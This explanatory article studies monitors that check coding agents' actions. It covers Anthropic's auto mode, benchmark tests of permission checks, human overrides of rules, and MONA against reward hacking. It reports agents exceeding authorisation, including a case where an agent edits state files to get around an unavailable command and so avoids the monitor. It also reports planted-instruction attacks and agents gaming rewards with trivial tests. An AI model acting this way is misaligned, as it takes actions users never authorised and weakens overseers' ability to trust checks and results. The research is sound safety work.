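### How auto mode checks an action

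Most actions never reach the monitor. A fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files or searching code, and users can add their own rules. Auto mode ignores user rules that would allow almost any command, such as one that permits every Python script, because they could let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, since the user can review those edits later through version control.

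The monitor judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In March 2026 it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first answers yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, without reasoning, and it is instructed to lean towards blocking. The action runs if the answer is no; otherwise, the monitor rereads the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. Using this slower check only on flagged actions saves computation.

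In the branch deletion, the monitor would read the request to "clean up old branches" and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanation or the list of branches that Git returned. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it should block the deletion. The agent would then receive the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user.

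Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent could talk the monitor into a bad decision, for example by claiming to own something it is about to delete. It removes the results of commands because they might include hostile instructions from a web page or file. When Anthropic put both back, the monitor did worse on a set of real overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript contains more of the agent's own framing. Another version, which read only the commands and not the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

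With this design, the monitor can't tell whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

### What each check gets wrong

Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Error | First check | Both checks |
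|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second, slower check can only release actions that the first one stopped, so it can't reduce misses. But it is better than the first check at telling harmless actions from overeager ones. If the first check's scores for the two kinds of action followed bell curves of equal width, loosening its threshold until false alarms fell to 0.4% would have raised misses to about 41%. With the second check, which reasons in writing, misses were 17% at the same false alarm rate.

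The 17% figure is rough because it represents nine of only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the monitor might find those harder too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, as in the earlier "clean up the PR" example. It sometimes treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. A monitor better at identifying dangerous commands would therefore have avoided few of these mistakes. Anthropic also tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

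### A test with unclear requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on their benchmark, AmPermBench, which has 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete branches or old build files. Each request makes the user's aim clear but doesn't fully specify which targets the agent may touch or how much it may change. The agent made 253 changes while carrying out the requests.

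The totals in this table come from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, and the split between columns follows from the percentages Ji and colleagues report.

| | Monitor judged | Monitor never saw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Unauthorised, allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| Authorised, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Authorised, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |
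| Total | 160 | 93 | 253 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised changes, a miss rate of 81%. Of these, 51 never reached the monitor because the agent made them by editing files inside the project. When the command it expected to use wasn't available, the agent often edited the file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. This happened most often with deletions of build files, for which the miss rate was 93%.

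Unseen actions account for 44% of the misses but only about 11 points of the 64-point gap between Anthropic's 17% and this 81%. The monitor allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised changes it did judge, or 70%. If it had also judged the 51 unseen edits and allowed the same share, it would have stopped about 15 more, and the overall miss rate would have fallen from 81% to 70%. The other 53 points come from changes that the monitor judged and allowed.

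A later experiment explains most of those approvals. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Claude Code's monitor missed 54% of unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. None of the three blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Claude Code's monitor, for example, blocked 11 of 24 unauthorised actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%).

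But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. A careful human reviewer with the same information couldn't have known the rule either, though they might have asked.

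Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope and had the monitors judge the same actions again.

| Monitor | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the sentence made the monitors more accurate, not just stricter. Real users would probably gain less, because these sentences came from the answer key and were always complete and correct. Replacing the monitor's model with a stronger one did not help Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second check and the system treats a refusal as a block.

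The experiment also measured the effect of hiding the results of commands. With the scope stated, a set of nine models missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations when given only the commands, because a job's number doesn't show who owns it. Adding the results of earlier commands cut that to 4%. Without the stated scope, adding those results brought no overall improvement, because a job's owner is useful information only if the monitor has also been told that colleagues' jobs are off limits.

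Some errors remained even when the monitor understood what the user had authorised. In one run, Codex's monitor rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and moderately risky, but approved 16 of them. Its written reasons for nearly all of these approvals mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. The monitor had judged authorisation correctly, but approved the actions anyway because it expected limited harm.

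### Later changes and evidence from real use

By August 2026, Anthropic had given the monitor more information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the monitor receives information about what would be lost. Before the agent sends code elsewhere, the monitor checks whether the destination is public. It also has a list of actions it should never approve, whatever the user says, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

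Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the monitor on artificial attacks before and after some of these changes. The monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Capable attackers and agents can find ways to evade monitors, so a miss rate measured on a fixed set of cases may not hold against them.

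In a second outside test, researchers tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the monitor's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The effect was clearer for Codex, where its monitor cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%. OpenAI has since updated that monitor.

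Anthropic made auto mode the default on most paid plans that month, and later versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic justified the change with the experiment with paid testers and the flagged sessions described in the previous section. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

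Counting only flagged sessions can make one mode look safer when both are equally safe. Suppose manual and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which did serious harm. If the system flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if the system also flags dangerous attempts that the monitor then blocks.

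The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Agents in auto mode work longer without interruption, which gives them more chances to do harm. The model that graded the sessions may also miss the same kinds of harm as the monitor. To find out which mode is safer, Anthropic would need to assign users to a mode at random, instead of letting them choose, and grade a random sample of all their sessions.

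### Judging the next action

Research monitors allow cleaner comparisons because their tests have known answers. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested monitors for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each monitor saw the user's request, the current screen and the proposed action, and labelled the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Human annotators had already labelled the 324 actions using the same information.

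The best monitor, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, judged 79.9% of the actions correctly. GPT-5.1 scored 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.2%, compared with 39.5% for always answering "unsafe". Newer models have since replaced all three. Gemini labelled every ordinary action correctly, but it was right on only 50% of 58 actions from tasks in which the researchers had planted a hazard. Always answering "allowed" would have scored 53% on those actions.

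This weakness mattered when Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used the monitor on 45 complete tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to clear the YouTube entries from the browser history. The agent could finish by deleting only those entries or by wiping everything, including entries from other sites. Without a monitor, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini checking each action, it still completed 28 safely, but it completed 15 unsafely and stopped before finishing the other two. The monitor had turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run, and halted a run that would have been safe.

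*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small monitor to judge actions before they run, instead of prompting a large general model. Language models generated the training examples in matched sets. In each set, an agent reached the same risky moment through identical steps, then took an unsafe action in one version and a safe one in another. Other examples used the same tools harmlessly, so that the monitor wouldn't learn to flag the tools themselves.

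StepGuard averaged 84.8% accuracy at judging single actions across two test sets. Before training, the same model scored 79.3%, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and an earlier trained monitor, TS-Guard, scored 84.0%. When StepGuard guarded an agent against planted instructions in two test environments, attacks succeeded 77% less often, and the agent completed only slightly fewer of its legitimate tasks. On a third test, which included openly harmful requests, the agent's harmfulness score fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also completed fewer harmless tasks, down from 71% to 53%.

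Training can easily make a monitor too lenient or too strict. Zheng and colleagues found that the untrained model recognised 99% of safe actions but only 22% of unsafe ones. AgentDoG, an earlier monitor built from a model of the same family, recognised 99% of unsafe actions but only 27% of safe ones. StepGuard's training counteracts this imbalance by giving more weight to whichever kind of action the monitor is currently judging less accurately.

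Blocking an action is also a crude response when only part of a plan is bad. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained to read the agent's stated plan along with its next action, which can ask for a revision. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and harmful instructions mixed into the user's request, attacks succeeded 11% of the time and the agent completed 74% of the legitimate tasks. With TS-Guard as the monitor in the same system, attacks succeeded 13% of the time, but the agent completed only 4% of the legitimate tasks.

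### Predicting what an action will do

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder, and then create a public link to that folder, and each step would look routine on its own. The monitor in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a numerical summary of the run so far and predicts how the proposed action would change it. From that prediction, it estimates the chance that the action is itself hazardous and the chance that the run is heading towards a hazard.

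It averages the second estimate over time in two ways, one with a long memory and one covering only recent steps. This leaves three warning signals, which it weights and combines. If a, b and c are the weighted signals, the basic formula is

risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Moderate warnings can add up to a high combined risk. For example, three warnings of 0.3 each give 0.66. The monitor interrupts the agent when either the combined risk or the immediate hazard passes a threshold.

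Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on part of the SafetyDrift benchmark, then tested it on the rest and on three other benchmarks without adjusting it. For each benchmark, the table compares DreamGuard with the best of six other monitors by F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. The rates are for whole runs.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard misses | DreamGuard false alarms | Best rival's misses | Best rival's false alarms |
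|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 4% | 4% | 4% | 33% |
| AgentDojo | 23% | 29% | 23% | 20% |
| ASB | 26% | 14% | 46% | 2% |
| ASSE-Security | 23% | 10% | 15% | 33% |

DreamGuard did far better on the benchmark it had trained on than on the others. The SafetyDrift test was probably small, since every miss and false-alarm rate on it is a multiple of 1/27, so a rate of 4% would be a single error. A run counts as caught if the monitor objects at any point, even after the damage is done. Still, the prediction step seems to help. When Lin and colleagues removed it, the false-alarm rate on ASSE-Security rose from 10% to 25%, while the miss rate hardly changed.

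Predicting a command's effects is harder when they depend on code the command doesn't show. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project defines what "clear" means. In one project the command deletes the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and its whole history.

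Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind. Each has a twin with the same request and the same command but harmless code, so a monitor that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two tasks apart. They tested one monitor under conditions that gave it different information about the command. In the last condition, the command ran in a sealed copy of the workspace, and the monitor read a report of what had changed before deciding whether to keep the result.

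| Information given to the monitor | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any monitor, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Predicting an action's effects made the monitor safer, but it still blocked most of the harmless versions of the tasks because the predictions didn't resolve its uncertainty. Observing the effects in a trial run nearly eliminated these false alarms. The two methods differed by only four harmful outcomes. A trial run replaces much of the prediction with an observed result, but it works only for effects that stay inside the copied environment, and code can behave differently the second time it runs.

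### Holistic or statistical?

Older studies compared experts with formulas, and language-model monitors don't fit neatly into either category. A model with fixed weights is technically a very large formula that turns text into a verdict. But the formulas in those studies did well because they treated the same evidence the same way every time, and because their weights came from past outcomes or at least had the correct sign.

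Monitors partly share the first advantage, consistency. They don't tire, and auto mode's catch rate stayed flat through long sessions while the paid testers' fell. But they aren't perfectly consistent. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's monitor judge the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Consistency also improved accuracy only a little in Goldberg's study of psychologists, where using the right scores mattered much more.

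Most monitors lack the second advantage. People wrote auto mode's rules, and although Anthropic tuned the first check on real overeager actions, it chose them because somebody had objected, not because they had done damage. StepGuard learned from labels produced by language models, so it resembles Goldberg's models, which copied a judge's opinions, including the judge's mistakes about what matters. DreamGuard is closer to statistical prediction because it learned its weights from labelled runs and set its thresholds from safe ones. But rules, a language model and human annotators determined which steps were labelled hazardous.

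A prompted monitor is therefore best treated as making holistic judgements, though more consistently than a person would. The same kind of model can become a statistical predictor if it is trained on outcomes, as Wen and colleagues' version of GPT-4.1 was on past research results.

None of these tests made the comparison Meehl would have wanted, between a monitor and a rule built from past outcomes. Wu and colleagues came closest, using 682 tasks in which a careless agent could do harm. They ran auto mode with a different model as its monitor and compared it with CARE, a system that applies hand-written rules to commands and consults a language model only when the rules can't decide. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, 15.0% with CARE and 19.7% with no check.

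## When a reviewer should overrule a rule

Auto mode and a system built mainly on hand-written rules did about equally well in Wu and colleagues' test, so an organisation might combine them by letting a rule decide ordinary plans and a reviewer overrule it when a plan looks unusual. But reviewers with that power often make the decisions worse.

### The broken leg

Meehl imagined a sociologist with an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema. It gives Professor X an 84% chance of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would ignore the equation, which leaves out hip casts because so few people wear one.

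A *broken-leg case* is one with a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not include. There are many different facts of this kind, and Grove and Meehl accept that together they could affect a sizeable number of cases.

Suppose a team's rule lets agents delete anything in a folder of temporary exports, because all 600 earlier deletions there were harmless. Last night the backup server failed, and an engineer saved the only remaining copy of the customer database to that folder. This morning an agent proposes to empty the folder. A reviewer who knows about the copy should block the plan even though the rule allows it, because the earlier deletions are irrelevant to whether this one is safe.

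Grove and Meehl complain that professionals use the broken leg to justify overrides that have much weaker grounds. Professor X's case depends on two near certainties: anyone can see the hip cast, and everyone agrees on how it will affect the professor's plans. A parole board that overrules a formula because a prisoner seems remorseful may be wrong about the remorse and about whether remorse prevents crime. The backup is like the cast, because the reviewer can look in the folder and knows that emptying it will remove the file. A reviewer who blocks a plan because the agent's explanation sounds evasive is more like the parole board.

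A striking detail can also seem less important when a reviewer compares it with other cases. Dawes and colleagues describe how the psychology department at the University of Oregon began rejecting applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, then secretly included anyone below it who seemed to have a special strength that grades and scores didn't measure. The committee didn't notice, and it rated none of these applicants highly enough to admit them. For each one, somebody above the cut-off had a comparable strength. The committee's ratings could have been wrong, so this doesn't prove that the cut-off picked the best students. But a reviewer alarmed by one odd feature of a plan can make the same comparison by asking how many harmless plans also have it.

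### Counting the disagreements

When the only options are to allow or block, a reviewer who departs from the rule is right exactly when the rule is wrong. Suppose the rule gets R plans right, and the reviewer overrules it k times and is right in r of them. The reviewer corrects r mistakes and introduces k − r new ones, so the number of correct decisions becomes

R + r − (k − r) = R + 2r − k

This is higher than R only if r is more than half of k. So if all mistakes are equally bad, overruling the rule helps only when the reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements.

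For example, a rule is right on 900 of 1,000 plans. A reviewer overrules it on 50 plans and is right in 15 of those cases. The number of correct judgments falls to 900 + 15 − 35 = 880.

This reviewer did better than chance but still made the results worse. The rule is wrong about one plan in ten, so about 5 of 50 randomly chosen overrides would be right. The reviewer's overrides were right three times as often. The more accurate the rule, the better a reviewer has to be at finding its mistakes before overriding it improves the results.

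By this arithmetic, the experts in the older studies were usually wrong when they disagreed with formulas. But Grove and Meehl point out that some of those disagreements came only from inconsistency. A few good broken-leg overrides could be mixed in with many careless departures. If so, forbidding deliberate overrides would remove the good ones without reducing the carelessness. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts usually follow the formula and set a high threshold for overruling it, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

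Mistakes in plan review are rarely equally serious. Suppose that missing a harmful plan is as bad as 100 false alarms, and that a reviewer blocks 50 plans the rule would have allowed, of which 2 would have done harm and 48 were harmless. The number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 854, but the reviewer has prevented harm equivalent to 200 false alarms while causing 48. With a ratio of 100 to 1, an extra block is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1 in 101, or about 1%.

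A reviewer has to meet a much higher standard to allow a plan the rule would block than to block one it would allow. If the reviewer allows 50 plans that the rule would have blocked and one does harm, the reviewer saves one point for each of the 49 harmless plans but loses 100 for the harmful one. A team could therefore let reviewers add blocks freely but require strong evidence before they remove one.

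The reviewer's extra blocks can be worthwhile even if the reviewer has no special insight, because the rule may be too lenient. The team could also block 50 more plans by making the rule stricter, so a fair test compares the reviewer with a rule that blocks the same number of plans. If the 50 riskiest plans that the rule now allows include three harmful ones, blocking all 50 would gain 300 − 47 = 253 points, compared with the reviewer's 152.

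### Hiring managers and bail judges

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could follow or ignore the rating. The researchers measured success mainly by how long new workers stayed, because the companies paid for weeks of training and half of those who left did so within about three months.

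A manager made an exception by hiring an applicant rated yellow while one rated green went unhired, or an applicant rated red while one with a better rating went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Introducing the test lengthened jobs by about a quarter, but by only about 9% where managers' exception rate was one standard deviation above average. Among managers at the same location, each standard deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with jobs that were 6% to 7% shorter.

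These figures could be misleading if managers hired yellow applicants only after green ones had turned them down, because the data didn't include job offers. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Greens who had waited stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance. If managers had seen something valuable in the applicants they made exceptions for, those workers should have stayed longer than the people they displaced. In the companies that recorded output per hour, the exceptions weren't noticeably more productive either.

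This is good evidence that managers made too many exceptions, but it doesn't show that they should have made none, because the main comparison was between managers who made more exceptions and those who made fewer. The jobs were also simple, and Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's own impressions may be more useful in complex work.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges, whose task was closer to plan review. They usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The report gave a recommendation to release or detain, along with risk scores that a points system calculated from facts such as age and earlier convictions. It also included details that the scores ignored, such as signs of mental illness. The 62 judges handled 37,855 cases in a large American city and overruled the recommendation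 in 18% of them. When the algorithm recommended detention, they overruled it more than half the time.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants, so strictness alone couldn't make a judge look better or worse. As in the earlier bail research, they used differences in judges' leniency to deal with the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

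About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the defendants they released missed court or were arrested again 2.4 percentage points more often than those the algorithm would have released. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only new violent crimes, so the judges don't seem to have been accepting more missed court dates to improve public safety.

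The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. That is only about six judges, and the share is uncertain, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. But the differences between judges weren't just luck. When a judge's earlier cases predicted that they would do 1 percentage point worse than another judge, relative to the algorithm, they did about 0.69 points worse in later cases.

Angelova and colleagues compared judges who were very likely doing worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and used the facts behind its score similarly, but they used the rest of the report differently. In a survey, the better group said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse group said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse group also became more likely to jail low-risk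 defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. An overseer who starts blocking ordinary deletions after a colleague loses data may be making the same mistake.

How long a judge had served didn't predict which group they belonged to. An organisation that wants only its best reviewers to overrule a rule would therefore have to choose them by their record. Each judge in this study had a record of at least 100 cases.

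### Why people give up on formulas

People may overrule formulas so often partly because they have seen formulas make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to tie their pay to either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had first seen the model forecast, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

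Daily experience makes rules seem less useful than they are. A developer overseeing an agent is annoyed when a rule blocks a harmless deletion, and knows exactly which rule to blame. But if the rule blocks a harmful deletion, the developer may never learn that the rule was right, because the deletion never runs.

In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers found that people were more willing to rely on an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting reviewers overrule the rule a few times might therefore keep them from abandoning it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that employers consider limiting exceptions, especially by managers who make many, but warn that limits could demoralise managers and keep those with useful information from acting on it.

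Being told how accurate a rule is doesn't stop people from overruling it. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Applying that rule every time would have produced 14 correct answers, but participants averaged fewer whether or not they knew a lot about baseball. The knowledgeable group did worse than the other group, apparently because they used the rule less.

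### When a person and an AI decide together

Those studies used a simple formula or test as the rule, but a reviewer may instead be overruling an AI monitor. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

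The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The shortfall was 0.27 for tasks that, like an overseer's, involved choosing between fixed options. This comparison is a little unfair to the combinations, because picking the better of two noisy scores after the fact tends to overstate the winner's performance.

The results depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single research project, with the same design and equally accurate AI, illustrate the difference:

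| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI. People who could barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

These experiments ended in 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find studies and extract results. It includes 420 papers, but only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those 171, the human-AI combinations performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The agents may have misread some studies, and the researchers'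 checks were small, but the pattern matches the earlier one in an almost entirely new set of experiments.

These results imply that letting users approve what Anthropic's monitor blocks would do more harm than good, if the monitor is as much better than people at recognising danger as the trial with planted commands suggested. But the monitor has to infer what a user meant by "clean up old branches", which the user already knows.

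It may therefore be better to give each of them the question they can answer best than to have both judge the whole plan. The evidence for dividing work this way is promising but limited. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the update, combinations with some division of labour did better, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

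### Scoring the questions separately

*Structured judgement* keeps the reviewer but takes away the job of combining the evidence. The reviewer scores several separate questions, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a verdict or a recommendation. A short form for agent plans could look like this:

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility: can somebody undo it? | Yes, and somebody has tested how | Probably, with some effort or before a deadline | No, or nobody has checked |
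| Scope: what will it change? | Only items the plan names | Items that match a pattern, with the matches listed | Items the plan doesn't list |
| Authorisation: did the user agree? | The user named the action and its target | The request implies it | Neither |
| Destination: where will the effects be? | The agent's own workspace | A system that other people share | Outside the organisation |

The branch deletion might score 1 on each question, for a total of 4 out of 8. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point for a team with few recorded outcomes, because equal-weight formulas have done well elsewhere as long as every item counts in the right direction.

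A simple total has two weaknesses. Suppose the user asked the agent to empty the exports folder and the plan names every file in it. Deleting the only backup would score 2 for reversibility, 1 for destination and 0 for the other two, so its total of 3 is lower than the branch deletion's. The form makes the reviewer check whether anyone could undo the deletion, but the total hides the answer. A plan that nobody authorised can also get a low total if it looks harmless. Codex's monitor similarly approved poorly authorised actions because they seemed small or reversible.

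Two additions would deal with this. First, if a plan scores 2 for authorisation, the agent has to ask the user, whatever the total. Second, the form needs a final line for broken-leg facts, where the reviewer can block a plan on one fact alone but has to write down the fact and how they checked it. "This folder holds the only copy of the customer database, and I have looked for others" would qualify, but "The plan seems careless" would not.

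Some of the best evidence for such forms comes from medicine. Wittman's scale for predicting recovery from schizophrenia combined psychiatrists' own ratings, using weights chosen from earlier research rather than fitted to the patients. According to Grove and Meehl, it was more accurate than the psychiatric staff for all five groups of patients, from those who recovered fully to those who didn't improve. Its lead was smallest for patients who improved slightly, for whom it was 46% accurate and the staff were 34% accurate. The pathologists' separate ratings in the Hodgkin's disease study also support such forms.

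The parole interviewers in Pennsylvania made four ratings that hardly predicted failure, which is evidence against expecting much from a form alone. Dawes and colleagues report one partial success. Among parolees convicted of new offences, the assault rating had a correlation of .27 with the seriousness of the offences, but any past heroin use had a correlation of .45.

One difference is that the interviewers' ratings were forecasts, while the pathologists rated what they could see on a slide. A form for reviewing agent plans should probably cover things a reviewer can check now, such as whether a backup exists, rather than how risky the plan is. However, Wittman's scale included some very speculative judgements and still did well.

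A form also can't supply missing information. If the request doesn't state its scope, a reviewer filling in the authorisation line has to guess, as the monitors in Yang and colleagues' experiment did. A reviewer who has already decided can choose scores that produce the verdict they want. That would be harder if different people or monitors scored different lines.

The team can use reviewers' reasons for overruling the form to improve it. Dawes and colleagues advise adding the facts that experts believe a formula has missed, then testing whether those facts predict anything. If several reviewers block deletions because no other copy exists, the team can make looking for another copy a standard check, so that later reviews don't depend on someone happening to know whether there is a backup.

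The written reasons also help a team judge its blocks in the override test. The team can't directly count how many blocks were right, because the blocked plans never ran, but it can go back to the exports folder and see whether the only copy of the database was there.

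## Rewarding plans for approval instead of results

Most of the evidence so far concerns verdicts that only decide whether a plan runs. Developers can also use verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn higher rewards. The agent may then learn to write plans that suit the reviewer.

### Why not just reward results?

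Rewarding results would spare the overseer from forecasting them, but it encourages *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that in 73.8% of evaluations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, coding agents raised their measured score without any real improvement. The gap between measured and real performance grew as the agents had more steps.

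Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who developed MONA, are most concerned about *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the reward. For example, an agent might write easy tests for its own code and then write bad code that passes them. A reviewer who looks at each step separately may find nothing wrong, and early steps can also weaken the checks on later ones.

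It can be hard to tell a hack from a brilliant idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder and turned out to be excellent. Go has an exact definition of winning, so the result settled whether the move was good. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a strange plan that scores well might be excellent, or it might be exploiting the measure.

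### How MONA changes the reward

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that leads to the highest total reward:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ for the next, and so on, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count less. MONA replaces this total with

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of the action's later benefit, made without seeing what happens.

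Suppose a grader checks whether an agent's tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, so thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9. The code the agent then writes scores 0.7 against the thorough tests and 1.0 against the trivial ones. Ordinary training without discounting optimizes the total, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it pushes the agent towards trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is 0.9 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making them trivial.

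In this example, MONA removed the incentive for the trick even though the grader never noticed it. But the agent can still gain by making its current step look better than it is. It could also take the first step of a hack by accident, if that step pleases the overseer.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments designed to encourage reward hacking. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model far weaker than today's. In both, MONA and ordinary training gave the agent the same rewards for each step, and differed only in whether the second step's reward also influenced training on the first step.

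In the coding experiment, the agent wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

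In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues had created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

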